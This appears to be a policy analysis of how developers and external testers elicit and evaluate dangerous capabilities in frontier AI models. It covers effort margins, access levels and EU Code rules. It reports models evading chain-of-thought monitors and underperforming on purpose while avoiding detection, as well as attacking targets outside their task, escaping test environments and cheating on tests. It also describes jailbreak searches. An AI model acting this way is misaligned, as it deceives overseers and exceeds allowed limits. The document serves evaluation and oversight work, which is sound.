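The study's results limit the case for fine-tuning. Unlike the password-locked models, gpt-oss had no deliberately hidden cyber skill and never refused the cyber tests, so training had little suppressed ability to recover. Its failures were mostly general, such as mismanaging time and giving up too early. In biology, most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser. An external tester with a helpful-only model and a good browsing tool might therefore have found much of the same gain without fine-tuning.

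The test was still not a worst case. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short because the training sets were small, the cyber set had no real undiscovered flaws, and the scaffolds were simple. An attacker could also train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The test therefore probably went well beyond a real attacker's effort in training methods, but only slightly beyond it, or even short of it, in scaffolds. The researchers also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them. That supports their claim that the release added little to what was already available, but it doesn't help to establish how dangerous gpt-oss is in absolute terms.

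### Is internal effort always larger?

The Future of Life Institute reviewed what eight developers reported about elicitation in their own tests. The review dates from late 2025 and covers models the developers have since replaced, so current practice may be better.

| Developer and model | Repeated attempts or extra computation | Tools and scaffolds | Helpful-only or specially trained versions |
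|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cyber, weapons and alignment tests | Cyber and weapons tests | Weapons tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 attempts in cyber tests; several in AI research tests | Tools in cyber tests; scaffolds in unspecified tests | Yes, in unspecified tests |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests; 50 in deception tests | Cyber, AI research and deception tests | Not listed |
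| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Even among the three companies that reported something, effort varied a lot. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts give a 40% chance of solving a task at least once, and fifty give 92%. Google's AI research tests used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both come to about 32 hours, but a model that needs an hour for a task would fail it in every 45-minute run.

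The other five companies may have done elicitation work without reporting it. But METR's single day of elicitation on a later version of R1 is more than DeepSeek is publicly known to have done.

The leading companies also shorten or skip tests under pressure. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had only days to test new models. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it didn't repeat its safety tests for the Pro setting, which uses more computation for each answer, because it considered the results for the ordinary setting a good enough guide. For GPT-5.6, it ruled out the Critical cyber level by testing Sol and applied the conclusion to the two smaller models. That saves a lot of work and is reasonable if Sol is better at everything relevant. But an external tester who spent a week on one of the smaller models might well have put more effort into checking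 it for that level than OpenAI did.

### What outsiders add

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of AI developers. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside testers can check the developer's work, test the same claim with different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. It adds that outside assessments complement internal testing and cannot replace it. Developers have an interest in saying so, but the point is hard to dispute because they have better access than outside testers.

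Developers often draw on outside expertise for their internal tests. OpenAI measures virology skill with 322 questions from SecureBio, and its hardest biology tests rely on unpublished laboratory data from companies and academics. In the gpt-oss study, the fine-tuned model was level with o3 on average across SecureBio's four tests, but below o3 on most of OpenAI's own.

External testers also ask questions that the developer might not. SecureBio had Astra rebuild biological AI models from published papers, and a helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance. Astra was also the first model in SecureBio's tests to design plausible proteins within the limits on time and computation. Irregular tests attacks on current software and hardware, including mobile phones. This work requires a collection of devices as well as skilled staff.

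On question sets, external testers seem to get results similar to the developer's with less effort. OpenAI measured 55.8% for Astra on its virology questions, and SecureBio measured 57.8% on a closely related set. The two treat refusals differently, which could by itself explain the gap. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI measured 55.5% and SecureBio 53.5%. A tester with prepared questions and a working connection can apparently match the developer's results on this kind of test within a short window.

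### Where one side found more

The largest known difference is in tests of Astra's cyber capability. OpenAI gave the model a goal, the source code of a widely used browser, standard tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. Its experts supervised but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked the model to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. A separate attack on a hardened operating system succeeded within 12 hours.

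Irregular also found Astra much stronger than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in Irregular's tests Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on hardened targets, so Irregular's results alone might have put Astra a level lower. OpenAI and Irregular had agreed about GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed against such targets in both sets of tests. A difference in effort may explain why they later disagreed about Astra, but Irregular also used different targets and kept the model off the public internet.

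GPT-5.6 Sol's score in Irregular's own tests also rose between the two system cards, from 10% (19 of 197 challenges) in July to 15% (34 of 226) in September. The sets of challenges differ, so the scores are not directly comparable.

OpenAI's staff also tested more fully than the UK institute whether Astra can hide misbehaviour from a monitor, a second system that watches for it. The institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it do this, but ran out of time for tests in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI completed such tests, including one in which it told Astra to break out of a restricted environment while doing ordinary programming. The model sometimes got past a monitor that read only its chain of thought, but never past one that also saw its actions.

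External testers have had their clearest successes against safeguards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The UK institute still found some in every round of its testing. Skilled people with a different approach evidently found weaknesses that the automated search had left in place. External testers don't always succeed, though. Four private firms found no jailbreak for Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

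The UK institute also noticed that the service Astra's users would get omitted up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning in long simulated cyberattacks. This could hinder anyone who relied on those summaries to monitor the model. According to the analyst firm Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the institute also saw the model attack targets outside its task in a minority of cases, even when the instructions made the limits explicit. OpenAI's own tests had found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its limits. Both findings can be true, and OpenAI may already have known about the exceptions. Companies seldom publish what they knew before an outsider told them, so it is hard to prove that their internal tests missed something.

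### Relying on the developer's results

External testers sometimes use a developer's results to fill gaps in their own, as METR did with OpenAI's test scores and incident reports when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers also cite external testers. Anthropic, for example, judged that Claude Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers at AI research, and said METR's testing was consistent with that judgment. This is a modest claim, because results from a short test can be consistent with a wide range of abilities.

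A developer can also simply assure a tester that its internal results don't contradict the tester's findings. The value of that assurance depends on how good the internal test was and how reliably the company would pass on bad news. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous capability. If it does, the developer's test would detect it 90% of the time and a short external test 50% of the time. Neither test ever gives a false alarm. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that the company would give a reassuring answer whatever its test found, perhaps because someone misread the results or left out the worst ones.

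| Evidence, all of it reassuring | Remaining chance that the model has the capability |
|---|---|
| Short external test only | 11% |
| Developer's assurance only | 8.5% |
| Both, if their errors are independent | 4.4% |
| Both, if the external test catches nothing that the developer would not have reported | 8.5% |
| Developer's test, with certainty that the company reports it honestly | 2.4% |

A company's assurance can be stronger evidence than a weak test, even if such assurances are wrong fairly often. The tester is right to take it into account, but should say how much of the conclusion depends on it. A reader who treats the tester's report and the company's system card as separate confirmations may be counting the same internal test twice.

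The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, because one model can mislead the developer and external testers in the same way. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so these results aren't evidence that it would underperform on its own. But OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did. Such a model's internal and external scores would both be too low, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that either was accurate.

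A tester can make an assurance more useful by repeating part of the work behind it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests starting with results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold, and notes that repeated tests often reveal coding errors or unexpected sensitivity to wording. Of OpenAI's hardest biology tests, Astra's score was closest to the threshold on one that involves predicting how well altered virus shells will package their contents. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, so a tester with a few days might begin there. The tester would need a nearly identical version of the model, the original prompts and scoring rules, and the test data, which came from a private company.

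## How much overload margin is left in an external test?

The overload margin is a difference in effort, which has no common unit, but converting the margin into points on the test's scale allows a rough estimate.

### A simple model

The model below is an invented illustration, not a published method, and its numbers are invented too. It needs three quantities:

- *R* is the effort applied in the test divided by the effort that users or attackers will apply. If *R* is 10, the tester did ten times as much as they will. If it is 0.1, the tester did a tenth as much.
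- *b* is the number of points a score rises for each tenfold increase in effort.
- *d* is the number of points that only fine-tuning can reach.

The margin is then:

margin in points = *b* × log₁₀(*R*) − *d*

The last term applies only if an attacker can fine-tune the model and the tester can't. The score a tester measures is the margin plus the capability in use, which is the score that users or attackers would reach.

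Suppose determined attackers, who can fine-tune a model, would get it to complete 35% of a set of hacking tasks. The developer considers the model dangerous if it completes 50% or more. Each tenfold increase in effort adds 10 percentage points, and fine-tuning adds 15.

| Tester | *R* | Can fine-tune | Margin | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10 | Yes | +10 | 45 |
| Outsider | 0.1 | No | −25 | 10 |

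The developer's score of 45 is 35 points higher than the outsider's 10, although both tested the same model. The developer applied a hundred times the outsider's effort, which accounts for 20 points, or 10 for each tenfold increase. Fine-tuning access accounts for the other 15. Both scores are below the threshold, but the outsider's is much weaker evidence of safety, even though someone who saw only the numbers would probably find it more reassuring.

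### Correcting the two scores

The developer's score of 45 needs no upward correction, because attackers will apply less effort than the developer did and so should reach 45 points at most. If *b* is 25 instead of 10, the capability in use is only 20, which is even further below the threshold of 50. The developer can therefore conclude that the model is under the threshold without knowing *b*.

A positive margin also offsets some ordinary measurement error. On a set of 100 tasks, a score of 45% has a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 55%, so it might be below the threshold only by chance. If the margin really is 10 points, the upper end of the interval for capability in use is 10 points lower, at 45%.

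The outsider has to add *b* and *d* to the measured 10, but nobody knows either value precisely for a new model. If *b* is between 10 and 25 and *d* is between 15 and 30, the corrected score is between 35 and 65, a range that includes values on both sides of the threshold. Even if the measured score were zero, the model's capability could be as high as 55, so no score could show that the model is below the threshold. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not change this.

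Very low scores also hide differences between models. If *b* is 10 and *d* is 15, the outsider would measure zero for every model whose capability in use is 25 or less, because a score can't be negative.

Removing just one of the two restrictions would halve the uncertainty, though the top of the corrected range would still equal the threshold. With fine-tuning but no extra effort, the outsider would measure 25, and the corrected score would be between 35 and 50. If the outsider instead matched the attackers' effort but still couldn't fine-tune, the measured score would be 20 and the corrected range would be the same.

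### Are the values realistic?

Published results give rough values of *b* for one kind of effort, the number of tokens. The average gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured work out to about 12 points per tenfold increase in tokens on FrontierMath, 6 on Humanity's Last Exam and almost nothing on HealthBench. On FrontierMath, the spread between models was nearly as large as the average gain, so a value from older models may be badly wrong for a new one.

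In AISI's example for cyber tests, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 18 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and AISI notes that such a rise could take a model past a risk threshold. A *b* of 10 to 25 is therefore plausible for hacking and mathematics but much too high for clinical questions. No comparable figure exists for skilled labour.

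The value of *d* is even less certain. Fine-tuning recovered a great deal of deliberately hidden skill in small models, but it barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. If *d* could be anywhere from 0 to 30, the outsider's corrected score would range from 20 to 65. That range makes it more plausible that the model is safe, but it could still be dangerous.

The combined effect might be larger than the difference between one model and the next. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites 2024 work by METR in which elicitation affected results on certain agentic tasks much more than the model version did. An under-elicited new model could therefore look no better than its predecessor. In a more recent METR comparison, the developers' own programming tools did no better than METR's default scaffolds, which suggests that the gap may now be smaller for testers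 with mature software.

*R* is difficult to estimate because few organisations say how much effort they expect from an attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether they justify the claim that their elicitation matches what potential attackers would do, that is, that *R* is at least 1. One company received 50% on this criterion. Its framework lists prompting, fine-tuning and tools as ways to avoid underestimating a model, but does not connect them to an estimate of attackers' effort.

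The cost of a successful attack could help with that estimate. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two of them work, the cost per success is $50. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks this cost first falls as the token budget grows, then rises as more attempts continue with approaches that won't work. A tester could use the budget with the lowest cost per success as the effort in use for a criminal group with limited money, which would probably spend close to that amount, but a government intelligence agency might be willing to pay ten times as much.

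### Problems with the model

The formula assumes that each tenfold increase in effort adds the same number of points. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives some support for this. It compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks. Performance rose in line with the logarithm of the amount of computation and did not plateau.

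But in later results from one of those simulations, The Last Ones, two of the five models McFadyen and colleagues studied levelled off within the 100 million tokens allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. A model may therefore gain little from extra effort when a task is far too hard for it or nearly solved, and much more in between. An external tester who adds the same 10 or 25 points to every low score will overstate the capability of some weak models.

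The formula also adds the effects of effort and access as if they were separate, but Charnock and colleagues point out that testers need time to use deeper access. A tester who receives fine-tuning access for three days might recover only 5 of the 15 points that fine-tuning could add.

Refusals can obscure this interaction. If a model refuses the first step of a task, giving it ten times as many tokens won't change the result. The tester would find a flat curve, estimate *b* near zero, and conclude that the token budget was ample. But the same budget might be far too small for a version that doesn't refuse, in which case a correction based on the model that refuses would be too low.

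### The margin shrinks after release

*R* also falls over time, because users keep working with the model after the test ends. Suppose that attackers' effort grows tenfold in the year after release. The developer's *R* falls from 10 to 1, the capability in use rises from 35 to 45, and the developer's margin falls to zero. The same increase lowers the outsider's margin from −25 to −35. At about 32 times the original effort, the capability in use reaches the threshold of 50.

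A tenfold increase in tokens isn't necessarily expensive. Attempts with up to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average in its cyber tests, so attempts ten times as long might cost around $100. AISI notes that capabilities that are too expensive today may become accessible as the price per token falls. Ten times as much skilled labour is much harder to find, although users can share a good scaffold.

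A developer that reports a positive margin could also state how long it expects the margin to last and which change in price or methods would end it. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the developer could use that estimate to schedule the next test. A developer that releases downloadable weights would need enough margin at release to cover several years of improvements.

### Safeguards and different kinds of users

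So far the comparison has been with attackers who can fine-tune the model. Most customers of a closed model can't, and they also face refusals and filters that a tester may have been able to switch off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's cyber tests as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* notes that this limits how directly the results apply to normal customers. Testing a helpful-only model already provides some overload relative to what those customers can do.

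Suppose that the outsider's score of 10 came from a helpful-only model, and that the safeguards take 15 points off what an ordinary customer can achieve. The same test then has three different margins:

| User | Capability in use | Outsider's score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with the weights, who can fine-tune | 35 | 10 | −25 |
| Customer with a working jailbreak | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| Customer who meets the safeguards | 5 | 10 | +5 |

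The table keeps *R* at 0.1 throughout. An ordinary customer would probably put in much less effort than someone who had stolen a model, so the last margin may well be larger.

That positive margin is useful evidence about a product that stays on the company's servers, as long as its safeguards hold.

### What a high score can prove

A high score on a short, restricted test can be a valid warning even when the margin is negative, though a low score on the same test is weak evidence that the capability is absent. If the outsider with one tenth of the attackers' effort and no fine-tuning measured 55, the model would be past the threshold of 50. Attackers with more effort and better access should do at least as well, and the tester could conclude this without estimating *b* or *d*.

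Some high scores, however, don't reflect the ability being tested. The model may have cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, or seen the answers in training. The tester can also inflate the score by overfitting, which means tuning the prompts to the same tasks that produce the final score.

To prevent overfitting, *Best Practice*, a guide from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK, the US and the EU, suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for adjustments and keeping the other 20% to 30% for the final score. With only 30 long tasks, that leaves six to nine for the final score, so an external tester with few tasks may have to choose between overfitting and a very noisy score.

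Comparisons between models can also be valid when the margin is negative. If a tester examines two models with the same effort and access, and both respond similarly, their scores will be too low by about the same amount and their order may still be right. METR could therefore place DeepSeek's mid-2025 models roughly level with the leading models of late 2024 without finding the upper limit of either group. But it had spent more time on elicitation for some of the earlier models, which may have disadvantaged DeepSeek's. Equal effort can also skew a comparison, because newer models tend to gain more from large token budgets.

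### How testers describe their results

In its report on the first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems without human help, because it had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network. The institute drew no such firm conclusion from the model's failure on Cooling Tower, an industrial simulation, and expected better performance with more than the 100 million tokens it had allowed. A newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in UK AISI's later results, but that version may simply have been more capable.

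METR was more willing to draw a negative conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. Even without a robust time-horizon estimate, it said it did not believe the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. In its report on the DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR also cautioned that the set-up was not robust to a model that underperforms on purpose.

Developers tend to be more definite. In its system card, OpenAI states that the GPT-5.6 models do not reach Critical in cybersecurity, citing tests in which Sol and Terra, a smaller model in the same family, could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but fell short of full autonomous attacks. This draws a conclusion about what the models can do from what they did in testing. A developer can justify that step if its tests applied clearly more effort than attackers will, but an external tester with a margin of −25 can't.

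*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers it unclear whether chemical and biological tests underestimate or overestimate risk, partly because they usually assess a single tool, while a real project might combine several AI systems. For those risks, it may be unknown whether the margin is positive or negative.

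### A check on the developer

It may be unfair to judge external tests by this standard if the developer carries out the proof test and the outsider only checks that the developer has done its job. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives two purposes for its model tests: to understand what models can do, and to try out arrangements for third-party testing. The International Network says that elicitation should reach the level relevant to a test's purpose, which isn't always the model's upper limit. It adds that third-party testers will often be short of resources.

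A check can be valuable with much less effort than a proof test, but it has to be comparable with the developer's work. Suppose the developer in the example claims a score of 45. An outsider who runs a different, weaker test will contradict this claim outright only with a score above 45. With a margin of −25, the outsider would get such a score only if the model's capability in use were above 70, which is 20 points past the danger threshold, so the test would catch only a very large error.

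Repeating part of the developer's own test under the same conditions is much more sensitive. If the developer claims a 45% success rate but the true rate is 60%, a single attempt at each of about 86 tasks gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 2 million tokens per attempt and a limit of 200,000 tokens a minute, this takes about 14 hours. With 50 million tokens per attempt, it takes about 15 days, so a rate limit can prevent even a modest check when each attempt uses many tokens.

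The repeated test would also repeat any mistakes in the original. If the developer's scaffold is poor, both sides will measure the same low score, and their agreement will show only that the developer reported its result accurately. The International Network advises testers to investigate when early results differ substantially from the developer's, because a provider may be serving a degraded version of the model. That is sensible, but testers who look for faults only when the results differ will tend to agree with the developer.

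Outsiders can also check the reasoning behind a safety claim without testing the model. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development. METR had access to non-public material, and its original review found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

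*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the awareness and stealth needed to scheme against its developer. The review objects that the company relied almost entirely on behavioural tests without arguing that such tests are enough for so serious a claim. Traditional safety engineering would combine testing with evidence such as formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment. Neither review had to find a dangerous capability to identify a gap in the developer's case, so a negative overload margin did not prevent them from identifying one.

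The distinction between checks and proof tests therefore addresses much of the criticism of external testers, but only if someone has done the proof test. Otherwise, an outsider has little to check. For example, METR described its test of DeepSeek-R1-0528 as preliminary, but DeepSeek had published no stronger one, so anyone deciding whether the model was dangerous had to rely on METR's result for more than it was meant to show.

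## Why do developers limit outside testers, and what would give testers more?

Developers decide how long outside testers can use a model before release and what they can do with it. Developers worry about leaks, accidents with unsafeguarded models, demands on their staff and delays to a launch. These concerns are legitimate, but they are better reasons to require precautions during testing than to limit a test to a week.

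### Secrets and stolen weights

AI companies guard details of how they build their models because competitors could copy their methods. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were worried in October 2026 that evaluators working inside the companies could take proprietary information to rivals. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio all work with more than one developer, and Charnock and colleagues point out that such testers could unintentionally pass on what they have learned.

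Deeper access can also reveal secrets directly. Log-probabilities can help a tester work out a model's size and parts of its design. A tester who can fine-tune a model and study its safety classifiers may learn how to get past them, and the tester's notes would then be useful to an attacker.

Theft of the weights would be worse, because the thief would have the model itself. But testers don't need a copy of the weights. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets testers use selected tools through an interface. For example, a tester could ask for a model's activations without being able to download the model. Charnock and colleagues add ordinary precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of which files a person opened, and supervised rooms for reading documents.

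More advanced protections are less practical so far. A secure enclave, for example, is protected hardware that could let a tester and a developer run a test together without either seeing the other's confidential data. Charnock and colleagues say such tools still need to handle large computations more efficiently, and that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

Testers take their own precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. But METR's *Updates* mention that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A small non-profit will struggle to match the security of a large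 AI company, so it makes sense to keep the most sensitive work on the developer's premises or servers.

Some of the precautions under discussion would hinder testers more than others. Reuters reports that developers might send an employee to observe evaluators at work, or bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observing would mostly take up the developer's staff time, although the developer's employees may speak less freely in front of an observer. The bar on working at two companies would be a bigger problem if it applied to whole organisations, because few can do this work and each could serve only one developer at a time. Separating teams within an organisation protects the same secrets and still lets it work with other developers.

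### Models without safeguards

Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Developers can make this unlikely by choosing testers carefully and recording what they do, but accidents are harder to rule out. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two external testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests. Some of these tests deliberately use lowered safeguards to measure what the model can do. OpenAI attributed the incidents to a combination of the test set-ups, the controls around them and the models' growing abilities.

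A developer therefore has good reason to ask where an outsider will run such a model. But keeping the model in-house doesn't remove the danger, since OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face and Claude models got out of Anthropic's test environments. The developer would do better to build one well-sealed environment and let outsiders work in it too.

Sealing the environment can lower the measured result, though. A model without internet access can't look up a published technique or download a missing tool, while an attacker's model can. Testers can make up for some of this by storing common tools and reference pages inside the environment, but they have to guess what the model will need.

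### Staff time

Someone at the developer has to set up the tester's accounts, explain the interface and fix faults. Anthropic has said that working with METR required significant scientific and engineering support. Charnock and colleagues add that companies may have few people who know how to set up the necessary security, and that those people may be busy. They are probably needed most just before a launch.

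Charnock and colleagues suggest that each developer appoint a liaison to coordinate the test, and that both sides follow common standards to spend less time negotiating. A liaison is especially useful in a short test, because a broken connection that takes two days to fix uses up 40% of a five-day window but 10% of a twenty-day one.

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry submission on the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice, makes a stronger objection. The document, which appears in the lobby register of the German parliament, doesn't name its author but argues the case of companies that develop AI models. It opposes a requirement to give external evaluators sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access, arguing that this goes far beyond current norms. It proposes that the Code instead recognise methods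 used after release, including outside research and bug bounties, in which a company pays people who report faults.

Bug bounties are a cheap way to add skilled labour, because thousands of people might look for faults in a popular model. But participants normally work with the public product, including its refusals and rate limits, and they start too late to inform the release decision. Bounties therefore work better as a supplement to tests with deeper access than as a replacement for them.

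The submission also objects to requiring developers to commit a set percentage of engineering hours. It argues that this would lock in current methods instead of encouraging better techniques and automation, and it prefers rules based on outcomes. It is right that hours are a crude measure, but the outcome of elicitation is hard to check. Tests are the only evidence of a model's full capability, so a regulator has no independent answer to compare the results with. A regulator can at least check how many hours and tokens testers used and which model version they had.

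### Release dates and changing models

Longer tests can delay a release, and a company that waits an extra month may lose customers to a competitor. Starting tests earlier avoids most of the delay. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. It also said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that testers of o3 received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

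Suppose a tester needs 20 working days. If it can't start until the final model is finished, the launch has to wait at least four more weeks. If it spends the first 15 days on an early checkpoint and needs only five days to repeat its main tests on the final model, the wait falls to one week.

Some of the early measurements may be out of date by launch, but most of the preparation will carry over.

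Charnock and colleagues also recommend stable access, meaning that a developer keeps a tested version available after replacing it. Someone who doubts a published result could then repeat the test. Without the old version, they couldn't tell whether a different result came from a mistake or from a change in the model. Stable access also makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs.

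### What the EU Code asks for

The Code of Practice contains detailed terms on elicitation, access and time. They apply to models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

Under Appendix 3.2, developers that sign the Code agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to reduce under-elicitation and to stop a model from deceiving its testers. The appendix mentions computing power, rate limits, scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. Signatories must match the elicitation of the relevant misusers and the way they expect people to use the model. For example, if customers will connect the model to a web browser and a command line, the tests must include both.

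Under Appendix 3.4, the people who run the tests should get adequate access to the model, including its activations, gradients and chain of thought where appropriate, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get enough computation for long and repeated runs, and engineering help to find bugs and refusals that lower a score. The appendix describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate amount of time for most evaluations. The final Code therefore kept the substance of what the industry submission opposed, but words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" leave the developer a lot of discretion.

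The 20 days are also open to interpretation, because they are meant to cover designing and debugging a test as well as running it. A developer might argue that a tester who prepared for three weeks on an older model and then had the new one for a week has had enough time.

Appendix 3.5 requires tests by independent outsiders in addition to the developer's own, with two main exemptions. A developer can skip the outside tests if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it looked for qualified evaluators early and couldn't find any, but it must then allow for the additional uncertainty. The exemption for similar models is sensible for a minor update, but riskier when the earlier model was under-elicited, because the developer then relies on a falsely reassuring result. The other exemption could become important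 if many developers want the same few testers in the same month.

In the European Commission's published text, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's development, at points they choose in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation. These tests need not meet the full standards of Appendix 3. Their results help determine whether a deeper assessment follows, so a light test with too little elicitation could miss a sign that one is needed. Signatories must still do a full assessment before they put the model on the market.

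Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act legally requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. According to the Commission's text, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that gives testers only a week doesn't automatically break the law, because the 20 days come from the Code, but it may have to explain how such a short test met the Act's standard.

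There is little public evidence that pre-release tests have become longer since then. On 22 September 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-deployment test of Claude Opus 5.5, so the usual kind of test has continued. The clearest change is that evaluators now work inside the companies for weeks or months. Anthropic and OpenAI have linked this change to a voluntary agreement with the White House, and Anthropic also links it to a promise by its chief executive, so the EU's rules may have had little to do with it.

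### AEF-1 and three levels of access

Other proposals address what counts as adequate access. The AEF-1 standard sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires enough technical access to assess whatever characteristic the evaluator is testing. An advantage of this approach is that access depends on the test. Testing how well a model answers chemistry questions may need only a helpful-only version, while a search for hidden behaviour may need the model's activations. But AEF-1 doesn't specify which kind of access each test requires, so a developer and a tester could both claim to follow it and still disagree about what access to provide.

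Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, and believe that these match three meanings of "appropriate" in the Code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Matching term in the Code | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
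| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative processes | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test result |

The levels would make system cards easier to compare, because readers could see how much a tester was able to examine. They are less useful for deciding how much access to give, because a developer has to know roughly how capable a model is before choosing a level, and the test is meant to find that out. Starting with deeper access and reducing it for later versions that turn out to be similar would be safer.

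A high level also doesn't guarantee much elicitation effort if the tester has only a few days or a strict rate limit.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it wanted to reduce the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

The team has six members. According to Infobae, they have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for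 other developers, but that it aims to share such details after an internal review when there is a strong reason. The rest of METR has no access to the team's work.

Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. These terms are much better than those for METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI had to approve the report. They also seem to result from recent bargaining. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, and that Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October. Anthropic disputes that this describes all of its discussions.

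METR is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers for outside evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says that evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing.

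In earlier work at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. One of Anthropic's founders, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says this assessment was separate from the embedded programme. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The founder accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

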